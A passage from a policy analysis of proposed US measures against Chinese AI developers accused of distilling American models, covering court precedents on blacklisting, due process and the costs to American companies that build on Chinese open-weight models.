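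Just Security suggests adding an antitrust safe harbour to H.R. 8283. A separate bill that Senator Banks's office announced in July would provide one, so H.R. 8283 could focus on privacy.

IAPS proposes to bar federal agencies from using any model developed by an entity of concern, with exceptions for research and national security. Because every company based in China is an entity of concern, the ban would cover Chinese developers that have never distilled an American model. Congress could limit the ban to companies that the assessment identifies as attackers, unless it wants a general ban on Chinese models for other reasons.

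Industry groups worry that the bill would burden cloud companies, which would have to check customers and their owners against more lists. Just Security accepts that the burden is real. Commerce could reduce it by publishing each listed company's known subsidiaries and other names, so that hundreds of cloud companies wouldn't each have to investigate them.

### How a company could answer the accusation

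Neither the introduced text nor the committee's amendment sets a standard of proof for the Attackers List. Commerce wouldn't have to notify a company before naming it, consider its reply, or give it a way to get off the list. The Entity List has harsher consequences but more safeguards, since a listing must be based on specific facts and companies can ask to be removed.

Suppose Commerce finds a pool of 5,000 accounts that carried requests from both Alibaba and Xiaomi, and attributes all of them to Xiaomi. Xiaomi might learn of the accusation from a government website. It wouldn't know which accounts Commerce meant or what share of the queries it was accused of sending. It could write to Commerce, but Commerce wouldn't have to answer. Its main recourse would be to go to court.

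Maldonado proposes publishing a summary of the evidence for each name on the list. She warns that the list would probably rely on developers' disclosures instead of independently verified evidence, and that opaque listings would invite legal challenges abroad. Her amendment conflicts with another part of the bill, which forbids Commerce to publish confidential information in the list without the owner's express permission. For example, Anthropic could supply the evidence against Xiaomi and then refuse to let Commerce publish it, even if Xiaomi needed it to defend itself.

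Congress could bar Commerce from using a developer's report to name anyone until the developer agreed to an unclassified summary. The summary could give the dates, the models, the approximate number of queries and the type of evidence used to attribute the attack, without revealing how the developer detects distillers. Some developers might then report less. But they could still send officials confidential tips to investigate, and Anthropic has already published most of this information about several companies.

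Commerce could send the company this summary 30 days before publication and consider its reply. It could also commit to removing companies from the list after a year without new attacks, which would give them a reason to stop.

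## What listed companies have won and lost in court

A company's chances in court depend more on which list it is on than on the evidence against it. Judges hardly examine the facts behind an Entity List decision, but they do examine those behind the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. In August 2026, three companies won at least partial victories against the Pentagon's list within two weeks. The US government hasn't yet listed a company for extraction, so no US court has reviewed such a listing, but these cases show fairly well what recourse a listed company would have.

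### The Entity List is almost out of reach

Companies usually challenge a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or lacks enough evidence. Congress largely barred such challenges to Entity List decisions through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Decisions made under that law are exempt from the APA's rules on judicial review, with two exceptions (50 U.S.C. § 4821).

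The Commerce Department put Changji Esquel, a textile company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List in 2020 for using forced labour by members of Muslim minorities. The company denied this, asked Commerce for relief without success, and sued. It sought a preliminary injunction, an order that protects one side while a case continues. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused in an opinion by Katsas (2022), *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*.

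The company could argue only that Commerce had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. To win, it had to show that Commerce had plainly broken a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute, not just made an ordinary legal mistake. The court repeated an earlier description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass".

Changji Esquel pointed out that the Act tells Commerce to list companies that threaten security in certain ways, such as terrorism or weapons proliferation, and mentions human rights only elsewhere. The court answered that another clause lets Commerce take any other action necessary to carry out the Act, unless the law prohibits it. The company also said Commerce had not given the "specific and articulable facts" its own regulation requires. The court doubted that breaking a regulation could ever count as *ultra vires*, and said *ultra vires* review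 doesn't cover whether the facts support the listing.

A company listed for extraction would probably lose on both points too. The Act's aims include preserving American military superiority and strengthening the defence industry, and Commerce could tie extraction to either. Proof that someone else had sent the queries would probably not help the company, because the court declined to consider disputes of fact.

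*BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) criticises how Commerce keeps expanding its idea of national security without clear justification. It connects this to a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. That ruling probably helps listed companies less than it seems to, because Changji Esquel had to meet a standard even harder to meet than the old deference standard, and the exemption from the APA is still in force.

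Changji Esquel had also accused Commerce of denying it due process, but it did not base its request for an injunction on that claim, so the court did not decide it. Due process is the most promising argument left for a company with ties to the United States.

### Errors that judges can see

Judges can review the Pentagon's list under the Administrative Procedure Act. In March 2021, Xiaomi won a challenge to an earlier version of the list, which would have barred Americans from buying its shares. The Pentagon had relied mainly on Xiaomi's heavy investment in 5G and AI and on a state award its founder had received for entrepreneurship. A federal judge thought this was poor evidence of military ties and blocked the listing. Two months later, the Pentagon agreed to drop it.

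A judge who applied the same standard to Zhipu's one-sentence listing would ask what its AI research had to do with the military. But Zhipu can't get that standard applied because it is on the Entity List.

WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that develops and makes drugs for other companies, won a similar case on 7 August 2026. The Pentagon had again published a one-sentence reason, alleging indirect state ownership and indirect affiliation with the army and a defence-industry agency. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the internal report behind that reason cited a 5.32% stake held by a fund linked to AVIC, a state aerospace company. It also cited research involving defence-supervised universities and a military hospital.

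The judge found factual errors in all three grounds, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The 5.32% was the share of the fund's portfolio invested in WuXi. The fund owned only about 0.001% of the company, a stake worth about $200,000, so the Pentagon had overstated the stake by a factor of more than 5,000. In the research, WuXi had served only as an outside laboratory, and the applicant for the military hospital's study was a European drug company.

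An extraction investigator could easily make the same kind of mistake. Suppose 90% of a developer's requests go through one reseller's accounts. If the investigator writes that the developer sent 90% of the reseller's requests, the developer gets blamed for thousands of strangers' queries.

WuXi had tried to prevent its listing. It briefed Pentagon officials in August 2024 and answered their written questions. It met them again in November 2025, unaware that the deputy secretary had already told Congress the company should be listed, and sent another letter hours before the new list appeared. But it did not see the internal report until the lawsuit, so before then it could only deny military ties in general terms and had no chance to correct the 5.32% figure.

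The injunction came 57 days after WuXi sued. By then, customers had cancelled contracts and moved work to competitors. American customers had provided about 70% of WuXi's revenue in 2025. The Pentagon can list WuXi again if it describes the evidence accurately and explains why it meets the legal test.

If the government's evidence for a listing is accurate, it doesn't have to be strong. In 2025 a district judge upheld the listing of DJI, the Chinese drone maker, and White & Case's *Court Upholds Department of Defense Designation of DJI as Chinese Military Company* warned companies to expect strong deference on national security. On 14 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit reversed part of that ruling in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), but it was still deferential about the facts. It let the Pentagon infer from a news article that DJI was receiving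 state benefits. The article said that companies with a certain official status received subsidies and tax breaks, and DJI was one of 1,636 companies with that status.

The court asked only for evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate". A developer's account logs would probably meet that standard if they came with a sensible explanation of how they point to a company. DJI also complained that the Pentagon had not listed Nokia Bell, Volkswagen or Nissan, which DJI believed had the same status. The court replied that the Pentagon need not investigate every similar company before listing one. A Chinese developer would therefore gain little in court by pointing out that other companies distil American models too.

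### When the government must show its evidence first

The Constitution's due process clause can require the government to warn a company before listing it, but only if the company shows that the listing takes away something the law protects. Under the courts' "stigma-plus" test, damage to its reputation is enough only if the company has also lost a legal right or the stigma largely shuts it out of its trade.

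In 2001, the D.C. Circuit set out what process the government owes a listed company, in a case brought by the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group that the State Department had designated a terrorist organisation. The court held that the department had to give the group notice, disclose the unclassified material it planned to use, and accept at least a written reply. It had to do so before the designation unless it could show a particular need to wait until afterwards.

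The court applied the same rules in 2014 to Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners. Ralls had bought four wind-farm companies in Oregon, near airspace used by the US Navy, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The court held that Ralls should have been allowed to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence.

On 18 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit extended these rights to companies on the Pentagon's list. Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, had lost before a district judge in 2025. The judge held that a company could be listed without actually supplying China's defence industry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025). The appeals court reversed his ruling on due process grounds and did not decide whether he was right about that. Garcia (2026) explained in *Hesai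 Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* that the listing hurt Hesai's reputation and automatically excluded it from certain government contracts. It didn't matter that Hesai had named no contract it meant to seek.

The Pentagon argued that the lack of notice had done no harm, because Hesai had not identified any evidence that would have changed the decision. The court refused to guess what Hesai might have said if it had seen the file, and ruled that the company was entitled to respond. But it left the 2024 listing in place while the Pentagon reconsidered, and the Pentagon had already listed Hesai again in June 2026.

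DJI had lost its own due process claim four days earlier. Its lawyers argued only that the stigma had shut DJI out of its trade, which was hard to believe because DJI is the world's leading drone maker. They did not argue that DJI had lost the right to compete for government contracts, which is the argument Hesai won on.

Anthropic, an American AI developer, has benefited from the same rules. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, based on a four-page memo warning that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation.

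In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it due process. The case also shows how badly officials can misunderstand an AI company they haven't consulted, since Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it and could have told them so.

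### Foreign companies with nothing in the United States

The judge stressed that Anthropic is an American company. She noted that officials can often make such designations without warning, for instance when the target is "a foreign actor lacking due process rights". The D.C. Circuit held in 1999 that a foreign organisation with no property or presence in the United States has no constitutional rights. The Iranian group that won in 2001 did have an office in Washington, and it claimed an interest in a small American bank account.

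The Pentagon's list covers only companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States, so the companies on it usually have some American connection. Hesai, for example, sued together with its American subsidiary. The Entity List can include companies that don't operate in the United States. A developer in Hangzhou with no American office, staff or bank account might have no due process claim, even if an Entity List decision rested on an obvious mistake.

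It is less clear whether online customers count. A Chinese developer might sell thousands of Americans access to its models without owning anything in the country, and a court could treat that as either a real presence or ordinary foreign trade. Opening an American office would strengthen the developer's claim, but would also give the Treasury assets to freeze.

Alibaba, one of the six companies in the September advisory, does not have this difficulty, because it has an American subsidiary and its shares trade in New York. It sued the Pentagon on 23 June 2026. The lawsuit concerns alleged ties to two Chinese state bodies, not extraction. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense* lists claims under the APA, the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment, which contains the due process clause. Tang (2026), in *Alibaba sues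 the US Defense Department*, reports Alibaba's complaint that it was losing supporters in the United States because of the listing.

Alibaba has so far won only a temporary injunction about lobbyists, and it is still on the list. The Pentagon may not give contracts to companies whose lobbyists also represent a listed company, and Alibaba had fired dozens of lobbyists after its listing. On 26 October a judge temporarily stopped the government from enforcing that rule over Alibaba's lobbyists, according to *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026). Alibaba can now hire lobbyists to argue against its listing.

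### Evidence that only the judge reads

Since 2024 the law has let the Pentagon show a judge classified evidence that the listed company and its lawyers cannot see. In DJI's case, the Pentagon blacked out its entire explanation for finding that DJI contributed to China's defence industry. The district judge upheld the finding, relying on the government's legal arguments and other parts of the Pentagon's report.

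The D.C. Circuit ruled that the district judge couldn't do that. A court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave, and nobody outside the government knew what those were. The ruling was narrower than Baptista and Chen suggest when they describe it as accepting DJI's argument that the unclassified record didn't support the finding. The district judge may now read the classified explanation and uphold the finding, and he may decide whether DJI's lawyers get any access to it, so DJI could lose without ever learning why.

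The European Union's Court of Justice took a stricter approach in 2013. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had been fighting an EU asset freeze since 2001, when the United Nations put him on a list of people associated with al-Qaeda. The court held that EU judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons is specific enough and has a solid factual basis. If officials won't produce the evidence, the judges must decide without it. They can look at secret material and consider whether the accused person could be given a summary without exposing the source, but they must take into account that he couldn't respond to what he wasn't shown. Most of the allegations against Kadi were detailed enough, but he won because officials had not backed them with evidence.

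A foreign company can bring such a case without owning anything in Europe, and several Iranian banks have done so and won. Like the Pentagon, EU governments can still relist a company that wins if they have new reasons. But under the Kadi rules, a company listed for extraction could at least force officials to either produce their evidence or defend the listing without it.

### An invented developer goes to court

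Suppose Northlake, an invented developer in Chengdu, buys 600 Claude accounts from a reseller to compare its new model with Claude. This breaks Anthropic's country limits, but Northlake does not train on the answers. The reseller has 3,000 accounts in its pool, and another customer uses the other 2,400 to collect training data. Anthropic attributes all 3,000 to Northlake. A classified intercept shows that Northlake paid the reseller, but not how many accounts it bought.

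| Government action | What Northlake could see | What it could contest in court | What it could realistically win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A short published reason | Whether the statute clearly forbids the listing; lack of notice, if it has US ties | Perhaps a chance to reply, while still listed |
| Pentagon list | A published reason and the unclassified evidence | The facts, the reasoning and lack of notice | A suspended listing or a new decision |
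| Blocking sanctions | Reasons and unclassified evidence, usually after the freeze | The facts and the reasoning; lack of notice, if it has US ties | A new decision, or removal |
| Attackers List, if Congress creates it | Its name; the bill requires no evidence | Possibly the facts | Possibly a correction |
| Public advisory | Whatever the agencies publish | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

Northlake reads in the Federal Register that it has been added to the Entity List for extracting American AI capabilities. It can ask the committee to remove it and enclose its invoice for 600 accounts. But it doesn't know that officials attribute 3,000 accounts to it, so it may not realise that the invoice matters. A court wouldn't consider the invoice, because it wouldn't review the facts behind the listing.

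If Northlake has an American subsidiary or property, it can try a due process claim, but it would have to identify a legal right it has lost. The best precedent may be a 1971 Supreme Court case about a Wisconsin police chief who put up notices forbidding shops to sell alcohol to a local woman. The court held that she should have had a hearing, because the notices took away her right to buy what other citizens could. Northlake could argue that it has lost the right to buy American goods on the same terms as other foreign companies. The government would reply that no foreign company has a right to American exports. The court in Changji Esquel did not decide this question, and the government's argument may well succeed.

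**The Pentagon list.** Northlake would have its best chance in court against this listing, but extraction isn't grounds for it. The Pentagon would have to find ties to the Chinese military or other specified state bodies, or a contribution to China's defence industry. If it did, and Northlake had a sufficient American connection, Northlake should see the unclassified evidence before being listed and could then correct a mistake like the one about WuXi's ownership.

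**Blocking sanctions.** The Treasury can freeze Northlake's American bank account without warning, because money can be moved in minutes. Northlake could challenge the decision afterwards. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that when the Treasury froze the assets of Al Haramain, an Islamic charity in Oregon, it should have given its reasons promptly and looked for ways to share the secret evidence, such as an unclassified summary or access for a lawyer with a security clearance. The charity still lost that part of the case, because the court thought these steps would not have changed the result.

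If a summary mentioned 3,000 accounts, Northlake would know to produce its invoice. The Treasury might answer that Northlake could have bought the other accounts through a front company. A deferential judge would probably accept that answer if the Treasury had some evidence for it, but should not accept a guess.

**The Attackers List and advisories.** The mildest measures may be the hardest to challenge. Courts generally review a decision under the APA only if it has legal consequences, and the stigma-plus test usually requires the loss of a legal right in addition to reputational harm. The September advisory imposes no restrictions, so the six companies would struggle to pass either test. Companies challenging the Attackers List might have the same problem, because the Entity List vote and the President's sanctions would be separate decisions. If Congress barred federal agencies from buying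 listed companies' products, the list would be harsher, but the companies would have a much better case against it.

### What better procedures could fix

The government's strongest argument for acting quickly is that a company with advance notice can prepare. Northlake could buy two years' supply of servers before an Entity List decision took effect, or empty its bank account before a freeze. In Hesai's case, the Pentagon said that companies might hide their ownership or move assets into new firms. The court accepted that this risk could justify delaying notice, but said the Pentagon hadn't shown why it applied to Hesai, which was already on the list.

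The same argument is weak for DeepSeek, which has known since June that a listing is pending. It is even weaker for a list that only makes names public, because a company would have nothing to stockpile or move.

Secrecy is easier to defend, but it makes attribution errors much harder to catch. Only Northlake and the reseller know that Northlake bought 600 accounts. Britain lets security-cleared "special advocates" argue against secret evidence on an excluded person's behalf, but they generally can't discuss the evidence with that person once they have read it. Such an advocate might notice that the intercept doesn't give the number of accounts, but couldn't ask Northlake for the invoice.

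The public summary that Maldonado proposes for the Attackers List would help here too, because the number of accounts comes from Anthropic's logs, which aren't classified. If Anthropic objected to fuller disclosure, Commerce could let Northlake's outside lawyers, but not its employees, read the material, as courts often do with commercial secrets.

Northlake would also need a chance to reply. If stockpiling is a real risk, Commerce could impose a temporary listing that lapsed after 60 days unless officials confirmed it after considering the company's reply. Even a temporary listing would do some harm, since WuXi's customers began leaving within weeks.

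The EU renews many of its sanctions every six or twelve months, whereas an Entity List entry lasts until the agencies remove it. An expiry date would make officials return to the evidence only if renewal required recent evidence and an answer to the company's objections. Otherwise, they could renew a listing without reconsidering it. The Pentagon posted WuXi's name in February 2026, withdrew it within about an hour, and used the same inaccurate sentence again in June.

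An independent reviewer with access to Anthropic's logs could pick 200 of the 3,000 accounts at random and count how many had a link to Northlake besides the shared reseller. If 40 did, the reviewer would estimate that about 20% of the pool had such a link, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Officials would then know they couldn't safely attribute the whole pool to Northlake.

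The government would have to choose and pay the reviewer, since a developer shouldn't select the person who checks its accusations against a rival. The check would take perhaps only a few weeks, and the committee's approved listing of DeepSeek has already been pending much longer. The reviewer still couldn't tell from the logs whether Northlake had trained a model on the answers, so officials would also need to ask Northlake about its 600 accounts.

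## American companies that build on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its main examples are Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen don't accuse any of the three of extraction, but each could be harmed if the government punished Alibaba or Moonshot for it.

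### What the companies use

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that cost at least $5,000 each to run. Together they cost at least $125,000, which could still be trivial for a company of its size. But one of the models is part of a larger system, and DoorDash estimated that replacing it could take up to six months. The company could switch most of its other uses almost immediately.

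Anysphere built Composer 2, a model it sold under its own name, on a base model from Moonshot. The public found out only when an independent developer identified the base, so a customer who wanted to avoid Chinese models could easily have paid for one.

Nobody knows how many other American companies build on Chinese models. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had paid nothing to Chinese developers, so their use wouldn't appear in sales figures. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) relays the chairmen's figure that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the preceding year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, though, because a testing program may download the same model a thousand times, while Airbnb needs only one copy to answer all its guests.

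When the inquiry began in April, the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) made the much stronger claim that the two companies' choices "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day". Airbnb's assistant, which helps guests with tasks such as changing a booking, is hardly critical infrastructure. The chairmen have a better argument about Anysphere's Cursor, because programmers at a bank or power company may use it to write software that other people depend on.

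### Price, performance and control

American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). In the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. TechRadar gives the maximum saving in its headline, *Chinese AI models threaten US industry by being up to 90% cheaper*.

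Whether a Chinese model saves a company money depends on which American model it is compared with. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek's models on 13 benchmarks and calculated that one small American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. The American model was closed, though, so it would not suit a company that wants to retrain a model on its own records or keep customers' data on its own servers.

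Extraction explains only part of the low prices, and Kimi might still be much cheaper if Moonshot stopped querying Claude. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and receive support from state investment funds and subsidised computing. Anyone can also host an open-weight model, and competition among hosts pushes its price towards the cost of running the chips.

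Some new Chinese model licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Under either change, Airbnb would keep any model it had already downloaded but might not get the next one. CNAS (2026) argues that dependence on Chinese models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage over foreign users.

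### One company, three measures

Tallgrass, a hypothetical software company in Omaha, sells a tool that answers questions about spare parts. It downloaded a Kimi model and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on its own manuals. Running the model on rented American servers costs $50,000 a month, while a closed American model would cost $250,000. Tallgrass earns $12 million a year, including $1 million from a military depot.

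| Measure | May Tallgrass keep running its model? | What it would have to stop or change |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry for Moonshot | Yes | Sending Moonshot unpublished code or other controlled items without a licence |
| Blocking sanctions on Moonshot | Unclear | Any payment or contract with Moonshot, and perhaps use of the model |
| Pentagon ban that covers derivatives | Yes, for private customers | Supplying the tool to the depot |

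If the model's developer were added to the Entity List, Tallgrass would hardly notice at first, because it could keep running the model, as users of Zhipu's models still can after its listing. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. But Tallgrass's customers might insist on a different model because they assume that the listing forbids this one.

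**Blocking sanctions** are much more dangerous for Tallgrass because nobody knows whether running a blocked company's published model counts as dealing in the company's property. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a licence that requires very large users to display the model's name. The Treasury could argue that a developer keeps an interest in the weights by attaching such conditions. It can also impose civil penalties on companies that break sanctions unknowingly.

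The closest precedent is Tornado Cash, open-source software that hid the origin of cryptocurrency payments. When the Treasury blocked it in August 2022, the code-hosting site GitHub removed the code and suspended contributors' accounts. Five weeks later, the Treasury explained that Americans could still copy, publish and discuss the code. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury couldn't block the parts of the software that ran by themselves, because nobody could own or control them. Tallgrass could make a similar argument about weights on its own servers, though Moonshot's licence weakens that argument.

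If the Treasury did forbid use of the model, the deadline for replacing it would matter as much as the price. Suppose the replacement takes five engineers, at $15,000 a month each, six months, which is how long DoorDash might need for its hardest case. The work would cost Tallgrass $450,000, and switching to the American model would add $2.4 million a year to its running costs, equal to a fifth of its revenue. A 30-day wind-down would leave it without a product for five months. The Treasury could avoid this by announcing that published weights are exempt, or by allowing at least six months to replace them.

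**Procurement ban.** Tallgrass could keep the Kimi model for everyone except the depot. If the depot accounted for a twelfth of its traffic, a separate American version would cost $450,000 to build and about $200,000 a year extra to run. Tallgrass might reasonably decide the contract was no longer worth keeping, and one bill could make even the separate version useless.

### The Senate's ban on derivative models

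According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the defence law for fiscal 2026 bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using AI from DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer, as well as other AI systems under Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean control. The defence secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism, but a spare-parts tool would probably not qualify.

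Section 1651 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, would go further. It names ten more Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu, and would also ban derivatives of their models. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 15 June. The House chairmen want a wider ban on Chinese models, covering high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and, with a narrow waiver process, all federal contract work.

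The Senate committee defines a derivative as a model derived "in whole or in material part" from another, whether by fine-tuning, distillation, merging or other techniques. Tallgrass's model clearly qualifies. An American model trained on 5,000 of Kimi's answers might also qualify, because the bill doesn't define "material part". Web pages now contain plenty of text written by Chinese models, so even a careful contractor may struggle to rule out some influence.

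A company that supplies a derivative would itself become a "covered artificial intelligence company". The existing law restricts AI from covered companies as well as named products, so Tallgrass might not keep its contract even with a separate version. The Pentagon could reject a tool built on an American model because Tallgrass sells a Kimi-based one to garages.

Much larger suppliers would have the same problem. In July 2025 Nvidia published a set of reasoning models built on Qwen and trained on DeepSeek's answers. Microsoft had released a modified version of DeepSeek's R1 three months earlier. A literal reading of the bill would make both covered companies for as long as they offered those models. The senators can hardly have intended this. The consequences would depend partly on guidance that the bill requires the Pentagon to issue.

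Many hosts compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, a technique called quantisation, so that it runs on fewer chips. The bill counts the compressed model as a derivative. A host that offers a compressed copy of Moonshot's model would therefore become a covered company under this clause, but a host that offers the original weights would not, even though the two models behave almost identically.

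The ban also has little to do with extraction. It names Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and 01.AI, which neither Anthropic's September report nor the agencies' September advisory accused. It doesn't name StepFun, which the agencies did accuse, though StepFun is a covered company anyway because it is based in China. The drafting is too careless for contractors to know what they may sell. One clause, for example, refers to "the Chinese company Mistral-rival Minimax".

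Congress could solve most of these problems by applying the ban only to the product the Pentagon buys, not to everything its supplier sells. It could also distinguish between higher and lower risks. A fine-tuned model may inherit a hidden weakness from its parent's weights, which is a good reason to test it or keep it off military systems. A model whose only link to the parent is training on a few thousand of its answers inherits much less.

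### Finding the model inside a product

A ban on derivatives works only if buyers can find out where a model came from. The next section of the Senate bill would require contractors to provide an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials", similar to an ingredients list, before the Pentagon bought anything that used AI. They would have to give each model's name, supplier, origin, lineage and licence, and supply an updated list within 48 hours of a request.

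This would have revealed Composer 2's origins to a military buyer. It would also be a lot of work for a small supplier, because the list must cover datasets, software libraries and hardware too. Tallgrass can easily write that its model comes from Kimi, but tracing every dataset it used would be much harder, and it would have to rely on Moonshot for information about the original training.

Model hosts face this problem on a larger scale. Alibaba said in 2025 that developers had made more than 170,000 models from Qwen. Checking each one for ten minutes would take about 28,000 hours, or 14 years of full-time work for one person, so a host would need software to do most of the checking.

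Software can recognise an exact copy of a model file, and it can often recognise a fine-tuned copy because most of the weights remain close to the parent's. It can't detect distillation this way, since the student model starts with different weights. Hosts would have to trust what uploaders told them, and an uploader who wanted to hide a Chinese parent could leave it out.

Cloud companies see even less, because a provider doesn't normally inspect the files on a server that Tallgrass rents. Adding Moonshot to the Entity List wouldn't require the provider to start inspecting them, because Tallgrass is an American customer running its own copy of Kimi. Under blocking sanctions, the provider's lawyers might want every customer to promise that it isn't using Kimi. The government could spare them this by stating whether a provider is responsible for models that customers install themselves.

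Hosts may also decide that Chinese models aren't worth checking and remove them all. GitHub's reaction to the Tornado Cash sanctions shows how quickly a company can overreact when the rules are unclear.

### What earlier listings cost American suppliers

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a New York Fed staff report by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with other American companies. The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% more than expected in the weeks after the announcements. The average loss in market value was $857 million, and the total was about $130 billion.

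Along with the fall in their share prices, the affected companies received less bank lending, became less profitable and employed fewer people. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover. The economists found no evidence that they replaced those customers with buyers in the United States or friendly countries. Investors may have overestimated the eventual losses, but the later falls in profitability and employment suggest they were broadly right to worry.

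These figures can't be used to estimate what listing Moonshot would cost DoorDash, because the suppliers in the study lost paying customers, while DoorDash is a user that pays Moonshot nothing and can keep the models it has. Its costs would come from replacing a model if sanctions forbade its use or customers objected, and from missing later versions if the listing slowed Moonshot down.

The finding about customers outside the controls probably does apply here. A lawyer who can't tell which Chinese developer will be sanctioned next has good reason to advise against using any of them, so a sanction against Moonshot could also deprive American companies of models from developers that have never extracted anything.

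In AI, the direct suppliers include companies that sell training data. The chairmen cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year from Chinese labs. Blocking sanctions would end those sales to any lab they covered. The sales are far smaller than chip sales, but the companies making them are also smaller.

A listing's effect on the company's own research is harder to judge. Huawei is the best-known example. After the Commerce Department listed it in 2019 and then restricted its supply of foreign-made chips, its revenue fell 29% in 2021. It still spent 142.7 billion yuan on research that year, or 22% of its revenue, compared with 15% in 2019. In 2023 it released a phone with an advanced chip made in China.

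Huawei might have invented more if the United States had left it alone, and few companies could afford to spend so much while their sales were collapsing. Still, its response shows that a listing can push a company to develop substitutes for American products. This partly applies to AI developers, since they need chips for training. But a listing does not stop their engineers from reading published research or downloading American open-weight models, so it cuts them off from less of what they need than it did Huawei.

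### Who gains from a crackdown

The companies that accuse Chinese developers of extraction sell closed models, which cheap Chinese models undercut. If sanctions forced Tallgrass to stop using Kimi, it would then have to spend $250,000 a month, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would compete for that money.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all faced lawsuits over their own training data. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, and authors and artists have sued Google. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Such cases support the critics' complaint that American developers also took text without consent.

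The accusers' best answer is that distillation can discourage investment in new models. Suppose an American developer spends $1 billion on a model and expects to sell 500 trillion tokens. It needs $2 of profit per million tokens to recover the money. A distiller that achieves nearly the same quality for $100 million needs only 20 cents on the same sales. If customers leave for the cheaper model within months, the first developer may decide not to build the next one, and distillers will eventually have less to copy.

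This is a serious argument, and the usual one for patents, but it holds only if the distiller's model gets most of its quality from American models' answers, which nobody has shown for Moonshot or Alibaba. American developers have also kept investing very heavily despite years of alleged extraction. A government that wanted to protect investment could start by improving defences against fake accounts, which would cost Tallgrass nothing.

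American software companies and the accusers have opposite interests. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that in December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to these models, saying that companies across many industries benefit from lower AI costs. Chinese state media make a similar argument for their own reasons. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (Global Times, 2026) cites Chinese experts who warn that such inquiries will raise costs for American companies and consumers. The experts are probably right about the costs.

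Developers of American open-weight models could gain from a ban on their Chinese competitors, but many also learn from those competitors' work. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour for American open weights, which would help these developers without taking anything away from users. The House chairmen also want a national effort to build American open-weight models. A ban would be much less of a problem for Tallgrass if a comparable American model already existed.

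Chip sellers tend to like open models from any country, because every company that runs its own model needs hardware. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised DeepSeek and Qwen as among the best open-source models and argued that they should run best on American chips. Like Anthropic, Nvidia has a commercial interest at stake, because it would lose sales if sanctions pushed Chinese developers to optimise their models for Huawei's chips instead.

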